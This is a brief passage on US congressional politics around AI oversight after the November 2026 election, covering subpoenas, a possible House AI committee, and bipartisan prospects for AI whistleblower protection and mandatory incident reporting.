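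The Democrats who won control of Congress in November have promised to use those subpoenas. They have not decided whether to create a special House committee on AI, and some incoming chairs oppose one because they want to keep their own jurisdiction, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Wiblin sees signs that large majorities in both parties might support whistleblower protection for AI staff and mandatory incident reports to Congress. If those laws covered government projects as well as companies, nationalizing the labs later would not cancel them.
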